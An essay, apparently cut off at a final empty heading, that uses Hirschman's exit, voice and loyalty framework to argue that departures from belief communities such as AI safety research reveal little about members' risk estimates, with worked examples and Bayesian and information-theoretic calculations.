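# Why exit from an epistemic community transmits little information about its beliefs

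## How a lost customer informs a firm in Hirschman's account

Economists and political scientists use "exit" to mean leaving an organisation, or ceasing to buy from it, instead of trying to change it. The usage comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is about how firms, organisations and states recover from decline. Hirschman argued that departures can help an organisation recover because its managers learn from them that something has gone wrong.

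How much those left behind learn from a departure depends on what it changes. When a bakery's bread gets worse, some customers go elsewhere and the month's takings fall, so the baker knows there is a problem without having spoken to any of them. Now take a research group that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), most of whose members put the chance of a catastrophe this century at about 30 per cent. One member comes to think the chance is closer to 3 per cent, finds the work less urgent as a result, and takes a job in another field. No comparable figure falls, since the group's grants continue and its papers appear as before, and colleagues may well put the move down to salary. If anyone later averages the members' estimates, the average will leave out the 3 per cent. It is harder to say what the remaining members can learn from this departure than what the baker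 learns from lost customers. Hirschman's account of the baker's case is the place to start, because he set out the steps by which a lost customer informs the firm.

The research group is a small belief community, meaning a group whose members come together around a shared view of a factual question and work from that view. The more common term is "epistemic community", but the political scientist Peter Haas, who popularised it in 1992, used it more narrowly for networks of professionals who have recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need, and who share values, causal beliefs, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Members of a belief community don't need credentials or an audience in government. The AI safety field, a loose collection of researchers, funders and campaigners who try to prevent large-scale harm from AI, includes some people who fit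 Haas's definition and many who don't.

A risk estimate is a person's stated probability that AI causes a specified catastrophe by a specified date. "Ten per cent" means little unless we know whether the speaker means human extinction or a lesser disaster, and whether the date is 2030 or 2100. The probability must be stated because private opinions can't be averaged.

Voice, in Hirschman's account, is any attempt to change an organisation by expressing dissatisfaction to it or to the public, such as a complaint at the counter, a strike or a letter to a newspaper. Loyalty is the attachment that makes a member slow to leave when things get worse. *Exit and Voice* (Hirschman, 2018), a later dictionary entry, adds that loyalty, unless it is blind, also moves people to speak, because they want to save an organisation they think of as theirs. The entry borrows the political scientist Guillermo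 O'Donnell's distinction between vertical voice, which members address to the people in charge, and horizontal voice, the talk and grumbling among members. Managers often notice discontent through this grumbling before anyone makes a formal complaint.

### From a drop in quality to a search for its cause

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) starts with a firm whose product gets worse through carelessness or bad luck while the price stays the same. Management could fix the fault if it knew about it. Some customers notice the decline and buy elsewhere, so sales and revenue fall. Management sees the figures and looks for the cause.

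Hirschman could see why economists liked this mechanism. He called it neat, because a customer either leaves or does not. It is impersonal, because buyer and manager never have to face one another and the firm learns how it is doing from "a set of statistics". It is also indirect, because customers leave for their own benefit, and if the firm recovers as a result, they did not intend that and usually do not care.

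For the mechanism to work, customers must be able to tell that quality has dropped, and they must have somewhere else to go. Their leaving must change a number that somebody in charge reads, and that change must hurt the firm. This last condition is easy to overlook because an ordinary business meets it automatically. A fall in revenue is both evidence of a fault and a penalty for it, so the manager who reads the accounts learns of the problem and has a motive to act.

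Hirschman described management's response with a reaction function, a rule that relates the size of the fall in sales to the amount of quality that management restores. In the simplest version, management does nothing after a small loss and restores quality in full after a middling one. After a large loss, the firm collapses because it runs out of money before any remedy can take effect.

Suppose a café has 1,000 regulars who each spend £10 a week, and its weekly takings of £10,000 vary by £300 either way with the weather and school holidays. Then the coffee gets worse. If 20 regulars leave, the £200 loss is within the usual variation, so the owner changes nothing. If 150 leave, the owner notices the £1,500 loss and still has £8,500 a week coming in to pay for a new machine. If 600 leave within the month, the rent comes due before the new machine arrives, and the café can't pay it.

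The size of the loss depends on how readily customers respond to a given drop in quality, which economists call the quality elasticity of demand. If customers hardly respond, management never learns of the decline. If nearly all of them leave at once, management learns of it only as the firm goes bankrupt, a case of what Hirschman called "too much, too soon". He concluded that a firm does best with a mixture of alert and inert customers. The alert customers warn management by leaving early, and the inert ones, who have not noticed the decline or cannot be bothered to switch, keep paying while management fixes the problem. In the café, recovery depends on both the 150 who leave and the 850 who stay.

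This was an awkward conclusion for an economist, since textbook competition works best when every buyer is informed and quick to move. Hirschman pointed out that if all buyers studied the consumer magazines and switched at the first bad report, firms would fail over lapses they could easily have corrected. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Hirschman 1974), a follow-up article that shares the book's main title, extends the point to organisations in general. Each needs some minimum of exit and voice to get any feedback on its performance, and each has a maximum for both, above which it falls apart.

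Hirschman arrived at the reaction function by reasoning and did not estimate its thresholds, which must differ a great deal between a café and a car maker. Wherever the thresholds lie, inert customers stay whether the coffee is good or bad, so a steady number of customers is weak evidence of steady quality.

### What a complaint adds

Suppose the café's loss falls in the useful middle range. The owner knows that people are leaving but not why. The cause might be the coffee, but it might equally be the prices, a rude waiter, a rival across the street or the roadworks outside, since any of these could produce a loss of £1,500 a week. The owner can try one remedy after another and watch the takings, but this is slow and uses up the patience of the inert customers. It would be quicker if somebody mentioned that the coffee tastes burnt.

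Hirschman thought the great advantage of voice was the information it carries, which he called "rich and detailed" in contrast to the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". He described exit as a powerful but "somewhat blunt" way of alerting management, and observed that people who leave are generally not trying to improve the place by leaving. So even in a market, where exit works as well as it does anywhere, management can learn from it that something is wrong but must find out what by other means.

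The 1974 article describes a situation in which that difference matters most. Hirschman took the example from a paper by the economists Richard Nelson and Michael Krashinsky on day care for small children. People buying oranges know what a good orange is, but parents find the quality of day care hard to judge, and, as Hirschman stressed, providers are not sure what good day care consists of either. Demand for the service had grown faster than anyone's knowledge of how to supply it. Providers in this position need to learn what good care is, and a parent who silently moves a child to another nursery teaches them almost nothing. Hirschman expected this wherever the motivation to solve a problem exceeds the understanding of it. That is a fair description of research on catastrophic risk from AI, where researchers disagree about both the size of the problem and the remedy.

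Voice is much more informative than exit, but some people leave without using it, mostly because complaining takes time and effort and some organisations punish people who do it. When a complaint would benefit everyone, each person can also hope that somebody else will make it. Hirschman suspected that much of what looks like apathy is real concern combined with that hope.

Hirschman later thought that in 1970 he had overstated how burdensome it is to speak up. The protests that year over the American invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University reminded him that people sometimes seek out the chance to speak and find it rewarding in itself. This happens chiefly where the public interest is at stake. Customers stop buying a food product when it tastes worse, but they protest when it endangers health. Similarly, when American universities came under pressure over pollution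 and racial discrimination by companies whose shares they owned, they generally decided to keep the shares and use their votes, despite Wall Street's long-standing rule that investors who dislike the management should sell.

People also speak more when leaving is hard. In 1966, the political scientists Orbell and Uno surveyed residents of Columbus, Ohio, about how they intended to respond to neighbourhood problems. Black residents were more likely than white residents of similar status in similar areas to plan political action instead of moving. Hirschman attributed this to segregated housing, which gave Black residents fewer places to move. The survey recorded only intentions, so it cannot show how many people acted on them.

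Workers can quit instead of complaining. The economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff argued in *What Do Unions Do?* (1984) that a trade union's bargaining conveys workers' grievances to management better than individual resignations do. They also found that fewer workers leave where there is a union, which suggests that some who quit silently would have stayed and talked if they had had a safe and effective way to do so. Hirschman regarded this work as the main application of his scheme in economics.

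### Complaints to airlines

For decades economists had little data on voice, since firms do not publish the complaints they receive. Twitter provided some, because most complaints there were public. For *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) bought every tweet from August 2012 to July 2014 that mentioned one of seven large American airlines, more than 11 million in all. They removed irrelevant matches, retweets and a few abnormal days, such as those around the storm Sandy, which left 3,860,528 tweets. The final version, *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman 2021), published in an economics journal, gives the total as 4 million.

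They measured quality by punctuality. For each airline in each city on each day, they counted the flights that left more than 15 minutes late or were cancelled, and compared this with the number of tweets about the airline from people whose Twitter profiles named that city. Only 36 per cent of the tweets came with a usable home city. They compared airlines in the same city on the same day, so a snowstorm that delayed every airline could not by itself produce the result.

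An increase of one standard deviation in late and cancelled flights was associated with an increase of 0.078 standard deviations in tweets. The effect is small for any single day, but it held up under several ways of locating the tweeters and counting the tweets. Tweets containing words such as "delay", "cancel" or "tarmac" increased twice as much as other tweets, and very negative tweets increased much more than very positive ones. Very positive tweets also increased a little. Some of these probably came from passengers the airline had helped, and others were sarcastic remarks that the software classified as positive. An airline's managers could therefore have learned from the tweets what was annoying people, which they could not have learned from a dip in bookings.

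The study also bears on a matter that Hirschman had left open, namely whether competition encourages complaint or discourages it. Customers who can easily leave have less need to complain. But their complaints carry more weight, since the firm knows that they can leave. Gans and colleagues settled the matter on paper by considering the firm's side as well. In their model a customer who meets with bad service can complain, at some cost in trouble, and the firm can offer a concession to keep the customer's business. The firm will do so only if the future profit from that customer is worth more than the concession, and the customer will bother only if the concession is worth more than the trouble. Both can be true at once when

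δ(p − c) / (1 − δ(1 − s)) ≥ C

where p is the price, c the cost of supplying the service, s the chance that something goes wrong on any one occasion, C the cost of complaining, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, the value today of a pound that arrives next period. The left-hand side is the largest concession the firm would find it worthwhile to make. With δ at 0.9 and s at 0.1, a firm that earns £10 on each sale would give up as much as £47 to keep a customer, while a firm that earns £1 would give up less than £5. If a complaint costs the customer £5 worth of trouble, customers of the first firm complain and customers of the second just leave.

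Competition reduces the margin p − c, so the model predicts more complaints where one firm dominates than where it has many rivals. A complete monopoly is an exception, because its customers cannot credibly threaten to leave. The tweets fitted the prediction. The same decline in punctuality produced about 85 per cent more voice where the airline operated between 30 and 50 per cent of a city's flights than where it had a small share, and more than twice as much where it operated over half. Airlines publicly answered 21.4 per cent of all tweets, and 34.7 per cent of those that used the airline's own Twitter name. They answered frequent flyers more readily than others, and people who received an answer were more likely to tweet at the airline again.

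Beard, Macher and Mayo found considerable support for Hirschman in an earlier study of complaints about local telephone service in the United States, *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*. Gans and colleagues report that the study found fewer complaints in more competitive markets. Those complaints went to the federal regulator rather than the companies, so the agreement between the two studies is encouraging but is not a replication.

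The airline data come only from Twitter users, and the study did not count the passengers who switched airline, so it measures voice but not exit. More importantly, airlines already know how punctual they are, since they have to report late flights to the Department of Transportation. The tweets could therefore be checked against an independent record, but the airlines can have learned little from them about how late their planes were. The study is good evidence that people speak up when quality falls and that what they say is about the fault. It offers little evidence on whether the airlines learned anything or ran their planes more punctually afterwards.

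### Where exit fails inside markets

Hirschman thought exit sometimes failed even for firms. The failures he found are instructive because customers do leave in each of them, often in large numbers.

A firm may learn nothing from losing customers when all its competitors are equally bad. Suppose three firms with 1,000 customers each sell the same faulty product, and every year 100 dissatisfied customers of each firm switch to one of the other two. If each firm gains as many customers as it loses, its sales stay the same, even though 300 people a year have acted on their dissatisfaction. Hirschman's 1970 book discusses this case under the heading "Competition as collusive behavior", because the firms could hardly do better by conspiring. He returned to it in 1974 to argue that exit may fail to reveal even that discontent exists.

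The three firms miss their losses because sales are a net figure, in which new customers offset those who leave. A firm that kept a record of individual customers would see that a tenth of them had gone. Subscription businesses now watch this number, which they call churn, closely. A firm that tracks churn knows that customers are leaving but not why, and it knows this only because it has their names on file. An organisation that looks only at its total headcount, and recruits as fast as it loses people, misses its losses in the same way.

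Another failure gave Hirschman the idea for the book. While studying development projects in the 1960s, he had looked at the Nigerian railways, which were performing badly despite lively competition from lorries. They were losing even the traffic that should have suited them best, such as peanuts sent some 800 miles from the north to the ports. The railways did not improve, although on the textbook view the loss of that freight should have forced them to. Hirschman's explanation was that the managers could count on the national treasury to cover the deficit. They had the statistics, but they faced no penalty for losing customers, so the news had no particular consequence for them.

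The lorries also drew away the shippers who minded the bad service most. These shippers were the first to switch to road transport, and they would have made the most trouble for the railways if they had had to keep using them. Hirschman thought that without lorries, public anger might eventually have forced reform. Instead, the railways got little voice and no useful shock from exit.

He generalised this into what is probably the best-known argument in the book, that those who care most about quality tend to leave first. Economists tend to assume that the first customer to go is the marginal one, who was barely persuaded to buy in the first place. That is true when prices rise, but it can fail when quality falls. Suppose two regulars at a cheese shop each spend £10 a week. One would stop coming if the same cheese cost more than £11, while the other, a connoisseur, would pay up to £20. If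 the price goes up by £2, the casual buyer leaves and the connoisseur stays. If instead the price stays the same and the cheese gets worse, the casual buyer hardly notices and values the difference at 50 pence. The connoisseur values it at £12, which is more than the £10 gap between what they would have paid and the price, so the connoisseur leaves and the casual buyer stays. The shop loses one customer in both cases, but in the second it loses the one who could have explained what was wrong with the cheese.

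Hirschman thought this happens only if the connoisseur has somewhere better to go, which usually means somewhere more expensive. Schools were his main example. When a state school declines, the parents most concerned about education move their children to private schools, though they still live among the people it educates. The state school then has fewer parents who will press for improvement, so it declines further and loses more of them. Hirschman did not think this was inevitable, and allowed that parents who have always felt powerless may begin to speak up once a voucher would let them leave, because the school then has a reason to listen.

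Evidence that exit weakens voice comes mostly from migration. Hirschman cites a study by J. S. MacDonald of rural Italy in the decade before the First World War, in which provinces with low emigration had a high socialist vote and militant labour, while those with high emigration had little of either. The discontented may have left some provinces and organised in others, but MacDonald attributed the pattern to differences in land tenure. Those differences could have produced both the emigration and the political quiet, so the correlation is only suggestive. Governments have still acted as if exit weakens voice. On Hirschman's reading, Fidel Castro let hundreds of thousands of disaffected Cubans leave, and accepted the loss of their skills, because the alternative was a secret police large enough to keep them quiet at home.

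By the same reasoning, people with no better place to go tend to stay and speak loudly. A standard model of elections in Hirschman's day held that a party could ignore its most committed members, who would never vote for the other side, and should court the voters in the middle. Hirschman replied that committed members have voice, and use it with special energy because they cannot leave. He pointed to the Republicans' nomination of Barry Goldwater for president in 1964 and the Democrats' nomination of George McGovern in 1972, both far from the centre of American opinion. This closely resembles what writers on belief communities call evaporative cooling, in which a group's average belief becomes more extreme because its moderates or doubters leave. The parties, though, learned how many voters their choices had put off when Goldwater lost 44 states and McGovern lost 49 in the November elections.

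## Why a departure from a belief community leaves no record

Belief communities hold no elections that would show how many people they have put off. A member who stops sharing the common view can leave at any time, and most of the steps through which a firm learns from losing a customer are missing.

### Who pays for the belief

Members of a belief community do not pay for the belief as customers pay for a baker's bread. Many earn their living from work based on it, funded by donors who have views of their own. If a researcher lowers their risk estimate from 30 per cent to 3 per cent and takes another job, the group saves a salary and keeps its grant until the end of the term. The donor, who may never have met the researcher, judges the next application on the group's papers and plans.

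The donors are also few. Between 2019 and 2026, the three main academic conferences on machine learning accepted 2,328 papers on AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, was thanked in 120 of them, while the next most acknowledged philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, was thanked in only 10. Acknowledgements are an incomplete record of funding, but the gap suggests that philanthropic money for this research is highly concentrated. Most of that money would continue even if a hundred researchers changed their minds, as long as one foundation did not.

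When leaders lose little by a departure, members also have less reason to speak up before they go. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach showed why with a model in which leaders and members divide something worth 1 between them. Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, supposed that if the members leave, they get q_C and the leaders get q_L, which together come to less than 1, so that a departure wastes something. Members who have not organised get an offer just good enough to keep them from leaving. If they organise, at a cost of w, they can bargain for half of what the departure would have wasted. Organising is therefore worth the trouble when

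w < (1 − q_C − q_L) / 2

Suppose leaving is worth 0.3 to the members. If their departure would leave the leaders with 0.1, the members will give up as much as 0.3 to be heard. If the leaders would keep 0.5 because they can easily find replacements, the members will give up no more than 0.1. Gehlbach's example is Russia in the 1990s, where workers often put up with long delays in their wages instead of striking, partly because their employers dominated the local labour market and had little to fear from resignations. A research group with a secure grant and many applicants is in a similar position.

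The model is about power, and everyone in it already knows what everyone else wants. Schoppa (2022), in *Taking Voice Seriously*, objects that models of this kind leave out what leaders learn from voice about their mistakes and how to correct them. The objection is especially strong for a belief community, whose leaders presumably want an accurate estimate and gain nothing by winning the argument. Gehlbach concedes that when leaders and members have no conflict of interest, leaders can just ask how they are doing, as Ed Koch did when he was mayor of New York.

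Some leaders would rather not ask why people leave. In *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty*, Levine points out that the heads of urban school systems hardly suffer when children leave for other schools, since the workload shrinks and the most troublesome people go. Levine concludes that exit confers no information at all. That is too strong for a firm, which can at least count the customers it has lost, but in a belief community usually nobody knows how many members have left.

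### Recruits take the leavers' places

The available figure is the size of the field, which is net of departures. About 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, roughly 300 of them on technical research and 100 on policy, campaigning and other non-technical work. By September 2025 the estimate was 1,100, with 600 in technical and 500 in non-technical work. Some of that rise reflects a fuller list of organisations, but a curve fitted to technical staff numbers from 2010 to 2025 still gives growth of 21 per cent a year. Publications have grown faster. The three conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019 and 744 in 2025. For 2026 they had accepted 999, with one conference still to be counted, and safety's share of all accepted papers had risen from 0.3 to 8.3 per cent.

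Growth can hide many departures. Suppose a field of 600 people grows by 21 per cent in a year, to 726. If nobody left, it recruited 126 people. If 90 people left because they had come to think the danger was small, it recruited 216. The total is 726 either way, although in the second case the field lost 15 per cent of its members. With 216 recruits, the headcount would fall only if more than 216 people left, which is over a third of the original field.

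The staff figures are also too rough to reveal a few departures. They come from searching for organisations and then estimating, largely from websites, how many people at each one work on safety. The list has 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where one of the researchers counted about 18. It has 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where a researcher thought perhaps a quarter of the work counted as safety work. One organisation, Apart Research, appears twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in another. If a group of 20 lost half its members, the change would be smaller than some of these errors. The list of technical organisations has a column for the year an organisation closed, but none for people who left.

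### Leaving by degrees

Such an equivalent would be hard to compile, because it is often unclear who belongs. Of the 2026 conference papers on AI safety that were available in full, only 150 of 954 had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019. The list of organisations was incomplete, so the true share is higher. Even so, many people who now publish on AI safety have no visible tie to the field's institutions, and they could stop working on the subject without resigning from any of them.

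People who do have such ties often loosen them one at a time. *The ones that walk away*, a dialogue posted online in January 2023, concerns effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and supplied many of AI safety's early researchers and donors. Its main character, Alice, has grown disillusioned and expects to stop going to the movement's events. She no longer wants to defer to its institutions, but she still thinks its main causes are important and would happily work for some of its organisations. Someone who judged membership by conference attendance would count Alice as a leaver, even though she might appear on a staff list.

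Alice is fictional, but several readers recognised themselves in her. One had taken a year's leave from the movement without knowing whether it would be permanent. Another mentioned people who share the movement's views but call themselves "EA-adjacent", and a third thought it sensible to drop the label once outsiders associated it with cryptocurrency and eugenics. These comments are too few to show how common any of this is, but they do show that people can drop the label while keeping the beliefs, so counting the people who drop it would be a poor measure of doubt.

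People also stay after their beliefs change. Schoppa recalls the political theorist Brian Barry's 1974 objection to Hirschman that people decide separately whether to leave and whether to speak, so they can speak as they leave, or stay and keep quiet. A researcher whose estimate has fallen to 3 per cent may stay for years, because the work is interesting or the mortgage is large, and simply stop arguing about the size of the risk. Suppose the estimate changes one spring, and the researcher drops out of the reading group that autumn and starts a new job the following summer. Colleagues will ask and be told about the job, since it is the only one of these events with a date.

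### The estimate loses one of its makers

A café's customers drink its coffee but don't help make it, so the coffee tastes the same after they leave. Members of a research group both help produce its risk estimate and rely on it when they choose what to work on. Hirschman's 1970 book describes this double role in officials who come to disapprove of a foreign policy they helped make. Officials who resign stop producing the policy, but as citizens they are still consumers of it.

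When a member leaves a belief community, the community's collective belief changes. If nine members put the risk from AI at 30 per cent and a tenth puts it at 3, the average is 27.3 per cent. After the tenth member leaves, the average is 30 and the disagreement is gone, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Someone who saw only the figures before and after could not tell whether the tenth member had been persuaded or had left. A firm's figures get worse when dissatisfied customers leave, whereas a doubter's departure makes a research group look more united, which most groups would take as a sign of progress.

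The group also loses the objections that this person would have raised to later papers and hires, and it can't easily make up for them by checking its beliefs directly. A café owner can taste that the coffee is burnt even if no customer says so, but a group that puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 30 per cent can't compare its estimate with the outcome for decades. Even then, a single outcome would hardly settle whether 30 per cent had been a better estimate than 3.

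### "In fairness to my family"

One reason to expect more talk from people who leave a belief community than from customers who change bakeries is that the community may still affect them after they leave. Customers who find better bread elsewhere can forget about the old shop. In the seventh chapter of his book, Hirschman considered public goods and "public evils", which people go on consuming whether or not they belong to the organisation that produces them. An official who resigns over a war, for example, still lives in the country that is fighting it. Hirschman argued that such a person really chooses between voice from inside and voice from outside, and that the natural form of exit is to resign in protest and carry on the argument in public.

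Hirschman, writing during the Vietnam War, noticed that American officials who disagreed with a policy tended to present their resignation as a private matter, undertaken "in fairness to my family". Such an explanation can leave colleagues worse informed than silence would, because colleagues who are given no reason may at least wonder about the policy.

AI risk is a public evil in Hirschman's sense, since changing jobs doesn't protect anyone from a catastrophe. A leaver who thinks the community has underestimated the danger is still exposed to it, and one who thinks the community has exaggerated it must still live with the results, such as misspent donations, wasted careers and perhaps unnecessary laws. But the first has a stronger reason to speak. Someone whose estimate of the risk has risen from 30 per cent to 60 finds the subject more urgent than before, whereas someone whose estimate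 has fallen from 30 to 3 has concluded that it matters less. Hirschman's argument that leavers still have reason to speak is therefore weakest for the doubters, whose estimates the community most needs to keep its average from drifting upwards.

A leaver also has little private incentive to write a careful essay. Suppose a leaver would give £10,000 to see the field's estimate corrected, and an essay has a 1 per cent chance of correcting it. The essay is then worth £100 to the leaver, which is hardly enough to justify a weekend's writing. If all 1,100 people in the field valued the correction as much, the essay would be worth £110,000 to them together, but none of them will pay for it.

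Explaining a departure publicly takes time, and it can also strain friendships and harm a career. The leaver's friends, and sometimes housemates, may still be members, and former colleagues write references and advise on grants. Some leavers have signed agreements not to disparage an employer. Anyone who publishes an estimate of 3 per cent also risks looking foolish later. Leavers may also stay quiet out of affection for the community. Alice, in the dialogue, feels driven to defend the movement whenever people criticise it on Twitter, and a leaver with the same reflex will not want to give the critics material. Learning enough to criticise a community seriously takes years inside it, and by then the critic has often lost confidence that anyone would act on the criticism.

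Speaking out can bring private rewards, including relief, a reputation for candour and, as Hirschman came to accept, the satisfaction of taking part in public life. Most of these require an audience, which a senior researcher may have but a junior one usually lacks. A junior researcher who leaves silently can also return if the new job turns out badly.

Some doubters stay for the reason Hirschman gave, which is that leaving would make the organisation worse and they would still have to live with what it produces. One reader of the dialogue, who felt much as Alice did, chose to stay because they expected the movement to deteriorate if people with such doubts left. Doubters who stay keep their estimates in the community's average if they also state them.

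### Departures that do register

Large donors are a partial exception, because their departure causes a visible drop in funding. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable arm, the Future Fund, stopped paying grants, including those for AI safety work. Recipients noticed at once, but they learned only about the exchange's finances, which had no bearing on the risk from AI. A donor who withdrew because of a changed risk estimate would cause the same drop in funding, so recipients would still need an explanation, though they would have a strong motive to ask for one.

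A well-known researcher's departure has a date and people hear of it, even if it costs no one money. The cause may still be a quarrel, a better salary or poor health, but journalists ask about it, and many people hear the answer if the researcher chooses to give one.

Exit can also tell people something without any explanation from the leavers, if enough of them go at once. The best-known case is the collapse of East Germany, which Hirschman later analyzed using his own scheme. For most of the country's forty years, exit had weakened voice. West Germany had the same language and gave East Germans citizenship automatically, and at least 10,000 people a year moved there even after the Berlin Wall went up, some with permission and some without. The East German government used this to push its loudest critics to leave. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* draws on more than 20,000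 pages of declassified applications and finds that active opponents were more likely than others to receive permission to leave, but also more likely to be punished for applying. Departures therefore reflected both the state's wish to be rid of certain people and those people's wish to go. After Soviet forces put down the 1953 uprising, there was little open protest until 1989.

In 1989 Hungary opened its border with the West, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it. That autumn, those who had stayed behind filled the streets of Leipzig, Dresden and other cities. Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, set out to explain how flight and protest, which people had mostly experienced as alternatives, could combine to bring down the regime. In a passage that Gehlbach quotes, he argued that the government's failure to stop the flight "signaled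 a novel, serious, and general decline in state authority". Gehlbach adds that the exodus may also have shown discontented people that they would not be protesting alone. They had been unable to tell how many others felt as they did, because the regime had discouraged the grumbling among equals that O'Donnell called horizontal voice. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, similarly argues that the mass departure gave protesters a focal point, an event they could rally around without organising beforehand.

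Local figures partly fit this account. Gehlbach reports that Pfaff and Kim, in a 2003 study, compared East German counties and towns and found that protest increased with emigration where few people were leaving and decreased with it where many were. We would expect this pattern if departures encourage those who remain until too few remain to march. But protest already looked less dangerous because the Soviet Union had let reform go ahead in Poland and Hungary earlier in 1989, and Mikhail Gorbachev openly supported it. The local comparison cannot show how much of the protest came from what people had learned by watching their neighbours leave.

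Still, the steady emigration of earlier decades had set off nothing comparable, and the exodus of 1989 differed from it in three ways that matter for any community. Everyone could see people leaving, because West German television, which most East Germans could receive, showed the crowds. The numbers were far outside the ordinary, with tens of thousands leaving within weeks. And there were few innocent explanations, because people do not abandon a flat and a car for a refugee camp over a minor convenience. By contrast, hardly anyone outside an AI safety group hears of an ordinary departure from it, the departure is one of a few that year, and AI companies pay well enough to explain almost any change of job.

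Even the East German exodus of 1989 revealed much less about what people wanted than about how unhappy they were. Some demonstrators in Leipzig chanted that they wanted to leave, and others that they were staying. Many of the dissidents who negotiated with the government that December hoped for a "Third Way" between communism and capitalism, while most of the public, according to Gehlbach, wanted the prosperity of the West. Voters settled the question in the elections of March 1990 by choosing the parties that promised the quickest union with West Germany.

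## How much an observer can infer from one departure

Colleagues in a small group usually notice when someone leaves, even if no statistic records it. How much they can infer about that person's beliefs depends on how much more often doubters leave than other members. A doubter here is a member who no longer accepts the shared risk estimate, whether or not anyone knows it.

### A fifth of the members doubt

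Suppose that 200 of a community's 1,000 members doubt the estimate, and that in one year 30 per cent of these doubters and 15 per cent of the other members leave. That makes 180 leavers, of whom 60 are doubters and 120 are not. A colleague who knows these rates should put the chance that a given member is a doubter at 20 per cent before that member leaves and 33 per cent afterwards. The leaver is still twice as likely to agree with the estimate as to doubt it.

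The general method is Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

If the odds that a member is a doubter are 1 to 4, and doubters leave twice as often as others, then a departure has a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds that the member who left is a doubter are therefore 2 to 4, or one chance in three.

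Even one in three is too high an estimate of the share of departures that doubt caused. At the ordinary rate of 15 per cent, 30 of the doubters would have left anyway, for a better salary or a partner's job. Doubt accounts for only the other 30, a sixth of the year's departures.

Information theory offers a way to compare this with what a colleague would learn by hearing the truth from the member. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin before it lands. A yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p has an uncertainty of

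H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If the share of members who are doubters is p = 0.2, an observer's uncertainty about whether a given member is a doubter is 0.72 bits. It is less than one bit because anyone who guessed that a member was not a doubter would be right four times out of five. A truthful statement from the member about whether they doubt removes all of this uncertainty.

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from observing another. To find it for departures, we need the uncertainty that remains in each case. Among the 820 who stay there are 140 doubters, or 17 per cent, which leaves 0.66 bits. Among those who leave the share is 33 per cent, which leaves 0.92 bits. Seeing someone go therefore makes a colleague *less* certain what that person believed, since one in three is closer to an even chance than one in five. Averaged over the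 18 per cent who leave and the 82 per cent who stay, the result is

0.722 − (0.18 × 0.918 + 0.82 × 0.659) ≈ 0.016 bits

so a truthful answer is worth about 45 times as much as knowing whether the member left.

The result depends on the assumed departure rates, which may greatly understate how often doubters leave. If doubters leave four times as often as other members, the departure gives an observer seven times as much information as before, but still less than a sixth as much as a truthful answer would.

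| | Doubters leave twice as often | Doubters leave four times as often |
|---|---|---|
| Doubters who leave in a year | 30% | 60% |
| Others who leave in a year | 15% | 15% |
| Chance that a leaver is a doubter | 33% | 50% |
| Chance that a stayer is a doubter | 17% | 11% |
| Information from seeing whether a member left | 0.016 bits | 0.11 bits |
| Information from a truthful statement | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits |

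If one member in five is a doubter, a colleague can be 90 per cent sure that a leaver was a doubter only if doubters leave 36 times as often as others. This is impossible where 15 per cent of the others leave each year, because 540 per cent of doubters would have to leave. The ratio is possible only if fewer than 3 per cent of the others leave. A single exit is therefore good evidence of doubt only where people hardly ever leave for ordinary reasons, as perhaps in a monastery or a political party that punishes resignation, and not in a young field whose members change jobs every couple of years.

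### Too little danger, or too little hope

A doubter, meaning anyone who rejects the shared estimate, may think it too high or too low. Suppose the community puts the risk at 30 per cent, while half of the 200 doubters put it at 3 per cent and half at 57. If both halves leave at the same rate, the year's 180 leavers include 30 who put the risk at 3 per cent, 30 who put it at 57, and 120 who agree with the community. The leavers' average estimate is still 30 per cent, so a colleague guessing one leaver's estimate would have no reason to move the guess up or down. A statement that gave the direction of any doubt would now provide 0.92 bits of information, while the departure would still provide 0.016.

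Work on a danger is worth doing only if the danger is real and the work can reduce it, and a member who loses faith in either may leave. Even people whose estimates of the danger have risen, and who therefore have more reason to care about it, may leave because they no longer think their work can help. Both kinds of doubt appear in online discussions of AI risk. One participant, who inclined to the most pessimistic views in the field, had no workable idea for making advanced AI safe and so had decided to cultivate a garden instead. Another had come to think it unlikely that an AI system would feign good behaviour during training, and then came to doubt that AI posed an existential risk at all. If both had been researchers and had quit, their colleagues could not have told from the departures alone which of them still believed in the danger.

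A member can also come to doubt only their own usefulness. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, rmoehn (2020) described a four-year attempt to become an independent researcher on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. In the full title, rmoehn adds that readers had better stay. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, an essay posted in August 2026, separates several judgments that people tend to conflate: that the problem is real, that the field deserves trust, that its social life is comfortable, and that a particular person's choices make sense. Any one of these can change without the others, and only a change in the first alters the risk estimate.

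Some of the most publicised departures suggest continued belief rather than doubt. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that the company was increasingly marginalising people who thought mainly about the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026), Mrinank Sharma warned in a letter resigning as a safety researcher at Anthropic that "the world is in peril". The article counted at least four prominent departures from AI companies in about a week and found that the reasons varied. Kokotajlo and Sharma still believed there was something to fear when they left, so an observer who took their departures as a sign that they had stopped worrying would have been wrong.

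### Eighteen leavers instead of fifteen

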